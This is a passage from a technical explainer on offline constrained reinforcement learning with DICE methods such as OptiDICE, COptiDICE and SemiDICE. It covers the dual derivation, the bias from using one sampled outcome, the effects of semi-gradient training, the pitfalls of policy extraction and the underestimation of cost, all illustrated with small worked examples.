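$$\begin{aligned}&\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R(s,a)-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)+\lambda\Big[(1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}}-\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)C(s,a)\Big]\\&+\sum_{s'}\nu(s')\Big[(1-\gamma)p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'|s,a)d(s,a)-\sum_{a'}d(s',a')\Big].\end{aligned}$$

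The task is now to maximise over $d\ge0$ against the least favourable choice of $\nu$ and $\lambda\ge0$. If $d$ gives some state $s'$ more weight than its inflow allows, the last bracket is negative for that state, and a large enough $\nu(s')$ makes the total arbitrarily low. If $d$ gives $s'$ too little weight, a very negative $\nu(s')$ does the same. The total can therefore be bounded below only if $d$ satisfies every flow constraint. The cost multiplier $\lambda$ cannot be negative, because the cost is allowed to be below the limit.

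The second step changes the order of summation in the term that contains $T$:

$$\sum_{s'}\nu(s')\sum_{s,a}T(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')].$$

The right-hand side requires only the distribution of next states after each pair $(s,a)$, from which the dataset contains samples, whereas the left-hand side requires every state-action pair that can lead to $s'$. The outflow term becomes $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\nu(s)$ in the same way. Apart from the divergence, the terms multiplying $d(s,a)$ now sum to the advantage $e(s,a)$ from the earlier formula for the density ratio, with $\nu$ as the value function for both the current and next states.

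One obstacle is left, since a sum weighted by $d$ is an average over visits of a policy that nobody has run. Writing $d(s,a)=w(s,a)\,d^D(s,a)$ turns it into an average over the dataset:

$$L(w,\nu,\lambda)=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda(1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}}+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)e(s,a)-\alpha f(w(s,a))\big].$$

The first term is the value of the starting states under the value function $\nu$. The second is the cost limit multiplied by $\lambda$. The third is the gain from visiting recorded state-action pairs more or less often than they appear in the data, minus the divergence penalty.

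### Reaching a single minimisation

This problem still involves maximising over $w$ and minimising over the multipliers. Lee and colleagues warn that using a neural network for each can be unstable and converge poorly. They avoid this by doing the minimisation last, which lets them solve the inner maximisation exactly.

Swapping the order is valid if strong duality holds, meaning that both orders give the same value. OptiDICE assumes that every state is reachable, which ensures strong duality because some policy then visits every state-action pair. With a cost limit, strong duality holds if such a policy also meets the limit.

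For fixed multipliers, the maximisation then splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. Each has the solution given earlier, $w=\max(0,(f')^{-1}(e/\alpha))$, which is zero where raising $w$ above zero would not increase the objective.

Putting this back into $L$ removes $w$ altogether. Let $f_0^*(y)=\max_{x\ge0}[xy-f(x)]$, which for the chi-square penalty is $y+\tfrac12y^2$ when $y\ge-1$ and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The problem becomes

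$$\min_{\nu,\;\lambda\ge0}\;(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda(1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\!\left[f_0^*\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

It is convex, because $f_0^*$ is convex and the advantage is linear in $\nu$ and $\lambda$. The slope of $f_0^*$ is the ratio $w$ itself, so the derivatives have a direct meaning:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\nu(s)}=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}T(s|\bar s,\bar a)\,w(\bar s,\bar a)\,d^D(\bar s,\bar a)-\sum_a w(s,a)\,d^D(s,a),$$

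$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda}=(1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}}-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w(s,a)C(s,a)].$$

At the minimum, the first derivative is zero in every state. This condition is the flow constraint for the reweighted data, so $w$ is a density ratio. The middle term of the first derivative comes from the next state's $\nu$, and in later methods that drop this term, $w$ is no longer a density ratio. When $\lambda$ is positive, the second derivative is also zero, so the estimated cost equals the limit.

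In the example of the machine that runs slowly or fast, suppose the machine ran fast 40 per cent of the time in the data, the chi-square penalty has $\alpha=0.5$, and the cost limit is 0.2 per unit of discounted time. The minimum is at $\nu(\text{normal})=2.2$, $\nu(\text{hot})=0.6$ and $\lambda=0.4$. The advantages of running slowly, running fast and cooling are $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.1$, so the density ratios are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. Multiplying these ratios by the data shares gives occupancies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are those of a machine that runs fast half the time. The minimised function and the original objective both equal 1.19, which is the reward of 1.2 minus the penalty of 0.01.

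### The training loop

A table of states allows a direct solution. For the chi-square penalty, Lee and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from counts and find $\nu$ by Newton's method. With continuous states a neural network represents $\nu$, and the loop works on random batches of transitions. Each transition has only one next state, so the loop replaces the average over next states with the $\nu$ of the one that occurred. In its basic form, before any safeguard on the cost estimate, the loop is:

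```
start with a network nu and a price lambda = 0
repeat:
    draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, c, s') and start states s0
    for each transition:
        e = r - lambda*c + gamma*nu(s') - nu(s)
        w = max(0, inverse of f' at e/alpha)
    loss = average of (1 - gamma)*nu(s0)
           + average of [w*e - alpha*f(w)]
    move nu one small step down the slope of the loss
    lambda = max(0, lambda + step*(average of w*c - (1 - gamma)*C_lim))
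    fit the policy to the recorded actions, using the weights w
```

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Both updates reduce the same function, unlike those of an actor-critic method. The full COptiDICE method is less simple because it replaces the average of $wc$ with an upper bound found by a further minimisation.

The loss is convex in the values $\nu(s)$, but when a network represents $\nu$, those values are not linear in its weights. The training problem is then no longer guaranteed to be convex, and gradient descent may stop short of the best solution. The published systems therefore include measures to stabilise training. In OptiDICE, Lee and colleagues add the constraint that the occupancies sum to one, with its own multiplier, even where the flow constraints already imply it, because it stabilised learning. In COptiDICE,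 Lee and colleagues use batches of 1,024 transitions and penalise steep gradients in the networks.

### Recorded actions and the policy's own actions

Every step of the loop that updates $\nu$ and $\lambda$ uses the recorded action. The network for $\nu$ takes only a state as input, so it cannot assign an inflated value to an untried action, as the network in Q-learning can.

Many methods that estimate density ratios lack this feature. *DualDICE* (2019) estimates the ratio for a policy that is already fixed. Its $\nu$ takes both a state and an action, and it computes

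$$\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\;a'\sim\pi(s')}[\nu(s',a')],$$

which equals the density ratio once training is complete. The pair $(s,a)$ and the next state come from the data, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy under evaluation.

| | OptiDICE and COptiDICE | DualDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the best policy | Evaluate a fixed policy |
| Input of $\nu$ | A state | A state and an action |
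| Action in the current state | Recorded | Recorded |
| Action in the next state | None needed | Drawn from the policy |
| Action in the starting state | None needed | Drawn from the policy |

The difference comes from the constraints. To evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$, the occupancies must reproduce its choices as well as the environment's transitions, so there is one constraint for each state-action pair:

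$$d(s',a')=\pi(a'|s')\Big[(1-\gamma)p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'|s,a)d(s,a)\Big].$$

Each state-action pair then needs its own multiplier. When the policy is not yet known, summing the constraints over $a'$ leaves one constraint and one multiplier per state.

Evaluating $\nu$ at the policy's actions does little harm if the data cover those actions, as evaluation methods usually assume. This assumption becomes doubtful when the policy changes during learning. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) reports that the policy may then sample an action very unlike any in the recorded experience, and notes that similar problems arise in offline learning.

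AlgaeDICE, an earlier method, starts from the same penalised objective as OptiDICE but improves a policy step by step and evaluates $\nu$ at that policy's actions. Lee and colleagues compared the two on a problem with one state, actions between $-1$ and $1$, and data from only part of that range. An ordinary actor-critic method produced diverging value estimates and moved its policy towards the unrecorded actions. AlgaeDICE did no better when $\alpha$ was small. OptiDICE kept its policy within the recorded range because it multiplies each action's share of the data by a ratio, and a share of zero stays zero. Since the two methods share an objective, this deliberately simple example shows that the way of solving the program matters as well as the penalty.

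The protection against errors from unseen actions covers solving the program, but not extracting a policy from the solution. The formula for $w$ needs a reward and a next state, so it applies only to recorded state-action pairs. To obtain a policy for continuous actions, OptiDICE fits another network to the advantages and then evaluates it at actions sampled from the new policy, which the dataset may not contain. COptiDICE fits its policy to recorded actions instead.

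### The bias from a single recorded outcome

In a deterministic environment, the loop can compute the exact loss from one next state, because the recorded next state is the only possible one. In a random environment, the exact loss averages the next state's value before applying the convex function $f_0^*$, whereas the loop applies $f_0^*$ to each outcome and then averages. By Jensen's inequality, the loop's result is never smaller, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the loop minimises an upper bound on the exact loss.

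For the chi-square penalty, the size of the excess is easy to work out. As long as no outcome has a ratio of zero, each pair adds

$$\frac{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'}[\nu(s')]}{2\alpha}$$

to the loss. The bias grows with the spread of possible next-state values and shrinks as the penalty becomes stronger.

This upper bound leads to optimism about cost. Suppose running fast overheats the machine only half the time and the other settings are unchanged, including data in which the machine ran fast 40 per cent of the time when normal. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda=0$ and unlimited data, the two losses give the following results.

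| Treatment of next states | Chance of running fast when normal | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.708 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| One recorded outcome at a time | 0.724 | 0.102 | 0.153 |

The two policies are almost the same, but the second cost estimate is a third too low. The correct ratio for running fast is 1.65, whether or not the machine then overheats. The loop instead gives a weight of 2.45 to fast runs that left the machine normal and 1.12 to those that overheated it. Its loss corresponds to a program that lets the ratio depend on the outcome as well as the action. That program can reduce the time spent hot by giving more weight to runs that happened to leave the machine normal, which no real policy can do. If the limit were 0.12, the policy would appear to comply and $\lambda$ would stay at zero.

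More data of the same kind do not correct this error, because the table already assumes an unlimited supply. Tests on simulated robots cannot reveal it either, because those environments are deterministic, as Lee and colleagues point out. The error can arise with hospital records or traffic logs, where the same treatment or manoeuvre can end in different ways. The problem is wider in AlgaeDICE, where the curved function is also applied to an average over the policy's actions. Lee and colleagues note that its single-sample loss is therefore biased even in deterministic environments.

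One remedy is to train a second network $Q(s,a)$ by least squares to predict $r-\lambda c+\gamma\nu(s')$. This averages over the outcomes before the curved function is applied. Kim and colleagues use such a network, but they combine it with a more far-reaching change to the gradient.

### Why later methods changed the gradient

OptiDICE performed worse than value-based methods on large continuous tasks, and its critics traced the problem to the way $\nu$ appears twice in the advantage. For one transition, the curved part of the loss pushes the network's weights $\theta$ in two directions:

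$$g_{\text{forward}}=-w\,\nabla_\theta\nu(s),\qquad g_{\text{backward}}=\gamma w\,\nabla_\theta\nu(s').$$

The forward gradient adjusts the value of the current state, and the backward gradient adjusts the value of the next. Consecutive states of a robot are often nearly identical, so a network responds to both in nearly the same way. If the two responses were exactly equal, the sum of the gradients would be $1-\gamma$ times the size of the forward gradient, or 1 per cent of it at $\gamma=0.99$.

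Mao and colleagues made this argument in 2024 for their method ODICE, and said that the cancellation could undo what the network had already learned. As Kim and colleagues describe it, ODICE removes the part of the backward gradient that lies along the forward one and keeps the rest:

$$g_{\text{forward}}+\eta\left(g_{\text{backward}}-\frac{g_{\text{backward}}\cdot g_{\text{forward}}}{\|g_{\text{forward}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{forward}}\right),$$

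where $\eta$ sets how much of the remainder to apply. This is an orthogonal-gradient update. The method f-DVL, which Sikchi and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the backward gradient entirely. That is a semi-gradient update, and it treats the next state's value as a fixed target, much as Q-learning does.

Both methods also replace the starting states in the loss with states from the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues show that this can be part of the same change. If the recorded policy began from the same starting states and its occupancies satisfy the flow constraints, then

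$$(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\nu(s)-\gamma\nu(s')].$$

Ignoring the gradient of $\nu(s')$ here too leaves only the average of $\nu(s)$ over the data.

To study the effect in its simplest form, Kim and colleagues define SemiDICE, which alternates between two updates. One fits $Q(s,a)$ by least squares to $r+\gamma\nu(s')$, as described above. The other treats $Q$ as fixed and chooses $\nu$ to minimise

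$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\alpha f_0^*(u)+\nu(s)\big],\qquad u=\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}.$$

With a cost limit, $r-\lambda c$ replaces $r$. Both networks still learn only from recorded actions, so SemiDICE keeps that advantage over Q-learning.

### The semi-gradient solution is a policy ratio

The proof is short. Setting the derivative of the loss for $\nu$ with respect to $\nu(s)$ to zero gives

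$$\sum_a d^D(s,a)\,[1-w(s,a)]=0.$$

Dividing by the state's share of the data gives

$$\sum_a \pi_D(a|s)\,w(s,a)=1\quad\text{for every recorded state},$$

where $\pi_D$ is the policy that collected the data. The weights are also non-negative, so $w\pi_D$ is a set of action probabilities and $w$ is a policy ratio. The inflow term has gone from the derivative, and with it the condition that enforced the flow constraints.

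Kim and colleagues state that the reweighted data violate the flow constraints, which is generally true but has an exception. Reweighting leaves each state's share of the data unchanged, so the reweighted data satisfy the flow constraints only if the new policy spends that same share of its time in each state. This is always the case when there is only one state.

The original machine, which always overheats after running fast, is not such an exception. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$, the two updates lead to these ratios:

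| Update | Slow | Fast | Cool | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Semi-gradient | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.231 |

The semi-gradient policy runs fast 60 per cent of the time in the normal state. Its policy ratio for cooling is 1, as in the earlier example. After weighting, the inflow to the hot state from fast runs is 0.25, but the total weight of the data in that state is only 0.167.

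The full-gradient cost estimate exceeds the limit of 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.4 and brings the cost down. The semi-gradient estimate is below the limit, so $\lambda$ stays at zero and the policy keeps violating the limit. A separate estimate of how often the new policy visits each state can correct this error. Without one, SemiDICE is unsuitable for problems with a cost limit, even if its policy earns high reward.

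In f-DVL, a parameter $\beta$ balances the two parts of the loss, and the weights in each state average $(1-\beta)/\beta$ instead of one. The weights are therefore a multiple of a policy ratio, and they equal the ratio itself only at $\beta=0.5$. ODICE generally reaches neither kind of ratio. A large enough $\eta$ can in principle recover the full-gradient solution for the curved part of the loss, but Kim and colleagues point out that $\eta$ is hard to choose and that the single-outcome bias remains. The starting-state term has also already lost its next-state gradient, so the two parts of the loss no longer match.

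### Measuring the violations

Kim and colleagues checked these predictions on the 300 random problems in which they also varied the penalty strength. Each problem had 30 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and every state-action pair could lead to four next states. The only reward was 1, given in the state hardest to reach from the start. The recorded policy was an equal mixture of the best policy and random choice, and it produced 30 runs per problem. They estimated the transition probabilities from those runs and gave each algorithm the resulting model.

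Two errors in the weights were measured. The first is the gap between the two sides of the flow constraint, summed over all states, which should be zero for a density ratio. The second is how far the average weight in each state is from one, also summed over all states, which should be zero for a policy ratio.

Only OptiDICE and SemiDICE with the added state-visit estimate had no flow violation. SemiDICE, f-DVL at $\beta=0.5$, and two methods from another family, SQL and XQL, produced policy ratios. ODICE generally satisfied neither condition. These results agree with the proof across penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10.

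The test used tables of states, so it provides little evidence of how closely neural networks approach these solutions. It does help explain why the semi-gradient methods succeed. Well-tuned methods earned similar returns in these small problems, and the semi-gradient methods had a pronounced advantage only in large continuous ones. If that advantage came from a better objective, it would probably have appeared in the small problems too, so it more likely comes from training or from the size of the state space.

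The full-gradient solution can give zero weight to every recorded action in a state, and Kim and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the state space grows. SemiDICE's weights average one in each state, so they cannot all be zero. In the exact program the zeros are harmless, since the best policy never enters those states. But a policy with small errors might enter them, and it would have learned nothing from the actions recorded there.

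### The problem that semi-gradient methods solve instead

SemiDICE turns out to be close to an established approach, behaviour-regularised learning, which deducts a penalty from the reward at each step according to how far the policy departs from the recorded one. Let $\rho_t$ be the policy ratio of the action taken at step $t$, and $r_t$ the reward. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise is

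$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha\,\frac{f(\rho_t)}{\rho_t}\Big)\Big].$$

Averaged over the policy's actions, the penalty in a state is the f-divergence between the two policies' action probabilities there. The solution contains two functions of the state. One, $U$, is a multiplier that makes the action probabilities sum to one. The other, $V$, is the state's value after the penalty, and the two satisfy

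$$V(s)=U(s)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\!\left[f_0^*\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-U(s)}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

The correct target for $Q$ uses the next state's $V$. SemiDICE has only $\nu$, which serves as $U$, so it leaves out the second term. For the KL function $x\log x-x+1$, that term is zero and SemiDICE solves the regularised problem exactly. For chi-square, if every recorded action has a positive weight, the term is $\alpha$ times the divergence between the policies in that state. In the machine's normal state, the term is about 0.04, compared with a value of 2.33. SQL and XQL solve the same problem, but SQL replaces the second term with a constant, while XQL uses the KL penalty and needs no approximation.

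The semi-gradient methods therefore apply a different penalty from the one in the linear program. Their penalty compares action probabilities, so it does not depend directly on how rarely a state appears in the data.

The full gradient and the semi-gradient treat states at the edge of the data differently. Suppose again that the log contains fast running but ends before the first cooling. No transition starts from the hot state, so if $\nu$ is stored in a table, the full gradient for $\nu(\text{hot})$ contains only inflow. With a chi-square penalty, minimisation lowers $\nu(\text{hot})$ until fast running has a ratio of zero, so it is excluded, as in the exact program. The semi-gradient update never adjusts $\nu(\text{hot})$, although the target for fast running depends on it. If $\nu$ is a neural network, $\nu(\text{hot})$ is extrapolated from other states, so an error can enter the estimate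 even though the method never evaluates an unrecorded action.

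## Turning the solution into a policy

Solving the program gives a weight $w(s,a)$ for each recorded state-action pair. Policy extraction turns these weights into a rule that an agent can use to choose actions, often in states that differ slightly from every recorded one. Even if the weights are exact, the extracted policy can choose actions that appear nowhere in the data.

### From weights to action probabilities

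In a finite problem the conversion is exact. Let $m(s,a)=w(s,a)\,d^D(s,a)$ be the pair's share of the data after weighting. Each action's probability is its part of the state's total:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{m(s,a)}{\sum_b m(s,b)}.$$

Any factor that depends only on the state cancels, so a policy's density ratios and its policy ratios give the same action probabilities.

With continuous actions the denominator becomes an integral over every possible action, which Lee and colleagues describe in COptiDICE as intractable. They use weighted behaviour cloning instead, which trains a policy network $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

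$$J(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

When every weight equals one, minimizing the loss is ordinary imitation of the data. A record with weight two counts twice, and a record with weight zero is ignored. The loss uses only recorded actions, so it doesn't require a value for any action missing from the data.

When $w$ is a density ratio, the loss can also be written as

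$$J(\theta)=\sum_s d(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)+H\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in $s$. The entropy $H$ does not depend on $\theta$. Cloning therefore performs a KL projection: among the policies the network can represent, it looks for the one closest to $\pi^*$, averaged over states.

Kim and colleagues point out that cloning also works with policy ratios, since the target in each state is the same. But each state then counts in proportion to its share of the data, which matters if the network cannot fit every state well. CORSDICE, their constrained method built on SemiDICE, clones with policy ratios and uses its estimate of state visits only to compute the cost. Its policy network may therefore use much of its capacity on states that the new policy rarely enters.

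### How unrecorded actions return

Suppose a vehicle must steer around an obstacle. In one state, half the recorded actions are $-1$ (left) and half are $+1$ (right). Both work equally well, so the exact weights all equal one. The policy network outputs a single Gaussian, a common choice for continuous actions.

The Gaussian that minimises the loss has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the weighted data. Its most likely action is 0, straight ahead, which is not in the data. If the policy samples its actions from this Gaussian, 52 per cent of them are more than 0.5 away from both recorded actions.

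The direction of the KL divergence explains the result. The projection heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to a recorded action with positive weight. It penalises probability placed elsewhere only because that leaves less for the recorded actions, so a wide Gaussian that covers both sides scores better than a narrow one on either side. Reversing the divergence would favour a single side, but computing it would require the target's density at the new policy's actions, where there may be no data. OptiDICE carries a similar risk when it evaluates its fitted advantage network at sampled actions.

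The cost estimate is correct for $\pi^*$, but it does not reveal the problem because the vehicle runs $\pi_\theta$. Suppose every action between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ hits the obstacle at a cost of 1. The recorded actions have no cost, so the estimate is zero and $\lambda$ stays at zero. Yet actions sampled from $\pi_\theta$ hit the obstacle 38 per cent of the time, and a controller that always takes the most likely action hits it every time.

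A stronger penalty can worsen the problem. If steering right earns 2 and steering left earns 1, a chi-square penalty gives weights of $1\pm0.5/\alpha$ for $\alpha\ge0.5$, and the fitted Gaussians are as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Target share of $+1$ | Most likely fitted action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

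As $\alpha$ rises, the target moves closer to the data, while the fitted policy's most likely action moves into the gap between the recorded actions. The divergence penalty applies to the solution of the linear program and does not constrain the projection that follows.

Plain CORSDICE uses a Gaussian passed through the tanh function, which keeps actions within fixed limits. The tanh function helps only when the good actions are near those limits, because it concentrates probability there. If two equally weighted actions lie on opposite sides of zero, the fitted density still peaks at zero unless both are beyond about 61 per cent of the maximum.

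The same problem arises with discrete actions if the policy chooses their parts independently. Suppose two robots carry a table, and in the data they both go left half the time and both go right the other half. A policy that picks each robot's direction separately gives each direction a probability of one half, so the robots pull in opposite directions half the time. *AlberDICE* (2023), which studies offline learning with several agents, warns that weighted cloning of OptiDICE's solution can select such OOD joint actions and produce an arbitrarily bad policy. A single robot can make the same mistake if its network chooses each joint's movement independently.

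### Mixture policies

COptiDICE replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture density network, which outputs the centres, widths and proportions of several Gaussians for each state. Lee and colleagues use five in their robot experiments. Two are enough for the vehicle, one centred on $-1$ and one on $+1$. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95 per cent of sampled actions fall within 0.2 of a recorded one.

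This remedy changes little in the rest of the method, since the loss is the same and sampling takes little compute. Its main limit is the number of components, which the designer must fix in advance. If a robot has three joints and each has two good positions that combine freely, there are eight good actions, and five narrow components cannot cover them all. Training may also settle on a poor solution in which two components cover the same peak and a wide one covers the rest.

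At run time, the controller has to sample from the vehicle's mixture or take the centre of one component. The mixture's mean is still 0, so using it as the action would undo the improvement.

More flexibility also brings a risk of overfitting. In continuous data, most states appear only once, with a single recorded action. A network flexible enough to memorise every record would reproduce that action whatever its positive weight. The weights affect the policy only where the network cannot fit the actions in similar states separately.

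### Diffusion policies guided by the ratio

A diffusion model does not need a fixed number of peaks. It generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, following a learned gradient that points towards likelier actions. D-CORSDICE, the diffusion version of CORSDICE, trains such a model to imitate the data and then steers it with the policy ratio. At noise level $k$, it follows

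$$\nabla_{a_k}\log\pi^D_k(a_k|s)+\tau\,\nabla_{a_k}\log\mathbb{E}\big[w(a_0|s)\,\big|\,a_k,s\big].$$

Here $a_k$ is the noisy action, and $a_0$ is the clean action it came from. The first gradient points towards actions like those in the data, and the second towards actions with high ratios. When $\tau=1$, their sum is the exact gradient for the target policy $w\pi_D$ with the same amount of noise added.

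Kim and colleagues follow an earlier diffusion method that was described as using density ratios, although its semi-gradient training produced policy ratios. They conclude that this mistake does not invalidate the method, because the two ratios differ only by a factor that depends on the state, and that factor drops out of the gradient with respect to the action.

Guidance can still lead to an action that is only a local maximum. D-CORSDICE therefore generates several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest $Q$. This step evaluates $Q$ at unrecorded actions, which training never does. If the diffusion model is accurate, the candidates resemble recorded actions, which limits the errors in $Q$. However, choosing the highest $Q$ among many candidates still favours actions whose values are overestimated.

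Selecting the candidate with the highest $Q$ can also push the cost above its limit, even if $Q$ is exact. In the example of the machine that can run slowly or fast, the best permitted policy runs fast half the time when the machine is normal, at a cost of 0.2. Fast running has the higher policy ratio, 1.25 against 0.83, and therefore the higher $Q$. With two candidates per decision, the machine runs fast 75 per cent of the time and the cost rises to 0.27. With 32 candidates, it almost always runs fast and the cost is 0.33. Raising $\tau$ above 1 also shifts the policy towards actions with high ratios. The estimate used to set $\lambda$ is for $w\pi_D$, so it accounts for neither change.

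Kim and colleagues searched over guidance scales of 1, 2 and 4 and candidate counts of 1, 32, 64 and 128. They reported the highest return among the agents that met the limit when evaluated, so they could discard settings that made selection too aggressive. A team without a simulator could not screen settings this way.

Diffusion also requires more computation. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, training a single CORSDICE agent took about 200 seconds, while pre-training the diffusion model took about 2,000. The pre-trained model only imitates the data, so a team can reuse it for other cost limits. Generating each candidate action then takes several passes through the network. *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that earlier guided methods also need a separate guidance network, which is hard to train because it depends on the unknown weights. The paper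 proposes a single diffusion model over actions and weights together.

When the good actions form a few well-separated peaks, a mixture takes less compute than diffusion and does not require a search over $Q$. Diffusion is worth the extra compute when the good actions form more complicated patterns, but under a cost limit it is safer to start with $\tau=1$ and one candidate.

### States that lose all their weight

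Extraction can also fail when a chi-square penalty gives every recorded action in a state a weight of zero. The exact formula then divides zero by zero. In weighted cloning, the state contributes nothing to the loss, so the network's output there depends on what it learned from other states.

Kim and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where OptiDICE left some cells with no defined action. They note that in such states, earlier DICE algorithms either choose uniformly at random among a finite number of actions or do not update the policy, which wastes data.

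In the machine example, a cost limit of zero is enough to cause the loss. With $\alpha=0.5$ and data from a machine that ran fast 40 per cent of the time, a cost multiplier of 4 brings the chi-square weights for fast running and cooling to zero. The exact policy never overheats the machine, so it never needs to cool it. But a network cloned with these weights learns nothing from the many recorded examples of cooling. If hot weather overheats the machine, the network may keep running it as if its state were normal.

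The mixed function that COptiDICE uses on simulated robots keeps every weight positive. At the same multiplier of 4, it gives cooling a weight of 0.28, which keeps the hot state in the training data. But the flow constraints allow cooling only if the machine sometimes runs fast, so the solution still visits the hot state and has an expected cost of 0.046.

Policy ratios avoid this conflict because they average 1 in each state, so they cannot all be zero there. Cooling keeps a weight of 1 no matter how rarely the new policy reaches the hot state. Kim and colleagues suggest this as another reason why semi-gradient methods do better in large continuous problems.

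The guarantee is weaker when each state appears only once. If $\nu$ could take any value in each state, the single recorded action would always get a ratio of 1, and the method would reduce to plain imitation. In practice, a network for $\nu$ gives similar values to similar states, so some records can get a weight of zero while records from similar states keep positive weights. Measurement is then needed to tell whether a whole region of states has lost its training signal.

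### Checks on the extracted policy

The effective sample size shows how many records the policy really rests on:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of records $n$ when all weights are equal and falls to one when a single record has all the weight. If the weights average one, then $n_{\text{eff}}/n=1/(1+2D)$, where $D$ is the chi-square divergence in the form $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. Copying one expert among ten contributors gives $D=4.5$ and an effective sample of 10 per cent. Successive records from one run are usually similar, so the calculation is worth repeating with the total weight of each run. The vehicle's effective sample is 100 per cent, so even the highest possible value does not rule out a bad projection.

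In a finite problem, the lost states are the recorded states where every weight is zero. With continuous states, one can group similar states and look for groups whose total weight is close to zero. Which states are lost matters more than what fraction are lost. Even a small lost group deserves attention if it contains most of the recorded recoveries from danger.

The check most likely to catch the vehicle's error is the distance from the policy's actions to recorded ones. In a sample of recorded states, generate actions and measure how far each is from the nearest action recorded in a similar state. The same measurement for recorded actions held out of the comparison set gives a baseline. Three details affect the result:

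- The actions must come from the procedure the agent will use when running, including any averaging or selection. The vehicle's mixture policy passes if it samples and fails if it takes the mean.
- The distance must cover the whole action. In the table-carrying example, each robot's direction is familiar and only the combination is new.
- Each part of the action needs a sensible scale, or a large harmless difference in one joint can hide a small dangerous one in another.

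If the distances are large, we can refit the policy with more mixture components and compare the weighted cloning loss on held-out records. Suppose the vehicle's recorded actions cluster around $-1$ and $+1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The loss falls from about 1.42 with one Gaussian to $-0.19$ with two, so the single Gaussian was the problem. If extra components barely change the loss, the cause is probably something else, such as too few similar states to compare with.

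## Keeping the real cost under the limit

A policy can exceed the cost limit when deployed even if it matches the program's solution exactly, because the program applies the limit to an estimated cost. The estimate comes from a finite dataset, and searching for high reward tends to select policies whose costs are underestimated.

### How selection hides cost

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and 20 policies have a real cost of 0.12. All of them earn more than any policy that really meets the limit. If their cost estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.02, each policy has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to comply. The chance that at least one does is 97 per cent, and the program will then choose a policy that breaks the limit. Four times as much data halves the standard error and lowers the chance of choosing such a policy to 37 per cent. In practice, the estimates are correlated because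 they share the same data, so the figures would differ, but the mechanism is the same.

The program also leaves no margin for error when the cost multiplier $\lambda$ is positive, because the estimated cost then equals the limit exactly. Even if selection caused no bias and the errors were symmetric, the real cost would exceed the limit about half the time.

### The worst case over reweighted data

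Lee and colleagues therefore apply the limit to an upper bound on the cost. The bootstrap, a common way to get such a bound, resamples the dataset many times and repeats the estimate on each copy. They rejected it because running a separate off-policy evaluation for every copy takes too much computation. COptiDICE instead calculates how high the estimated cost could go if the records had slightly different weights.

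Let $x=(s_0,s,a,s')$ be a recorded sample, consisting of a starting state and a transition. For a given density ratio $w$, the bound is the solution of

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\tilde p}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w(s,a)C(s,a)]\\ \text{subject to}\;\; & \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon,\\ & \tilde d(s')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde d(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\tilde p_0(s')\quad\text{for every } s'.\end{aligned}$$

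Here $\tilde d(s,a)=\tilde p(s,a)w(s,a)$ is the occupancy under the new weights, and $\tilde d(s')$ is its total over the actions in $s'$. The maximisation moves weight towards records that raise the cost, and the KL limit $\epsilon$ restricts how much weight can move in total. The last line applies the flow condition to the reweighted records, so the worst case can't contain more visits to a costly state than the transitions into that state allow.

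This KL divergence compares two weightings of the same records. It does not limit how far the policy may move from the data; the separate penalty $\alpha D_f$ does. A policy identical to the recorded one has zero penalty, but its cost bound still rises with $\epsilon$.

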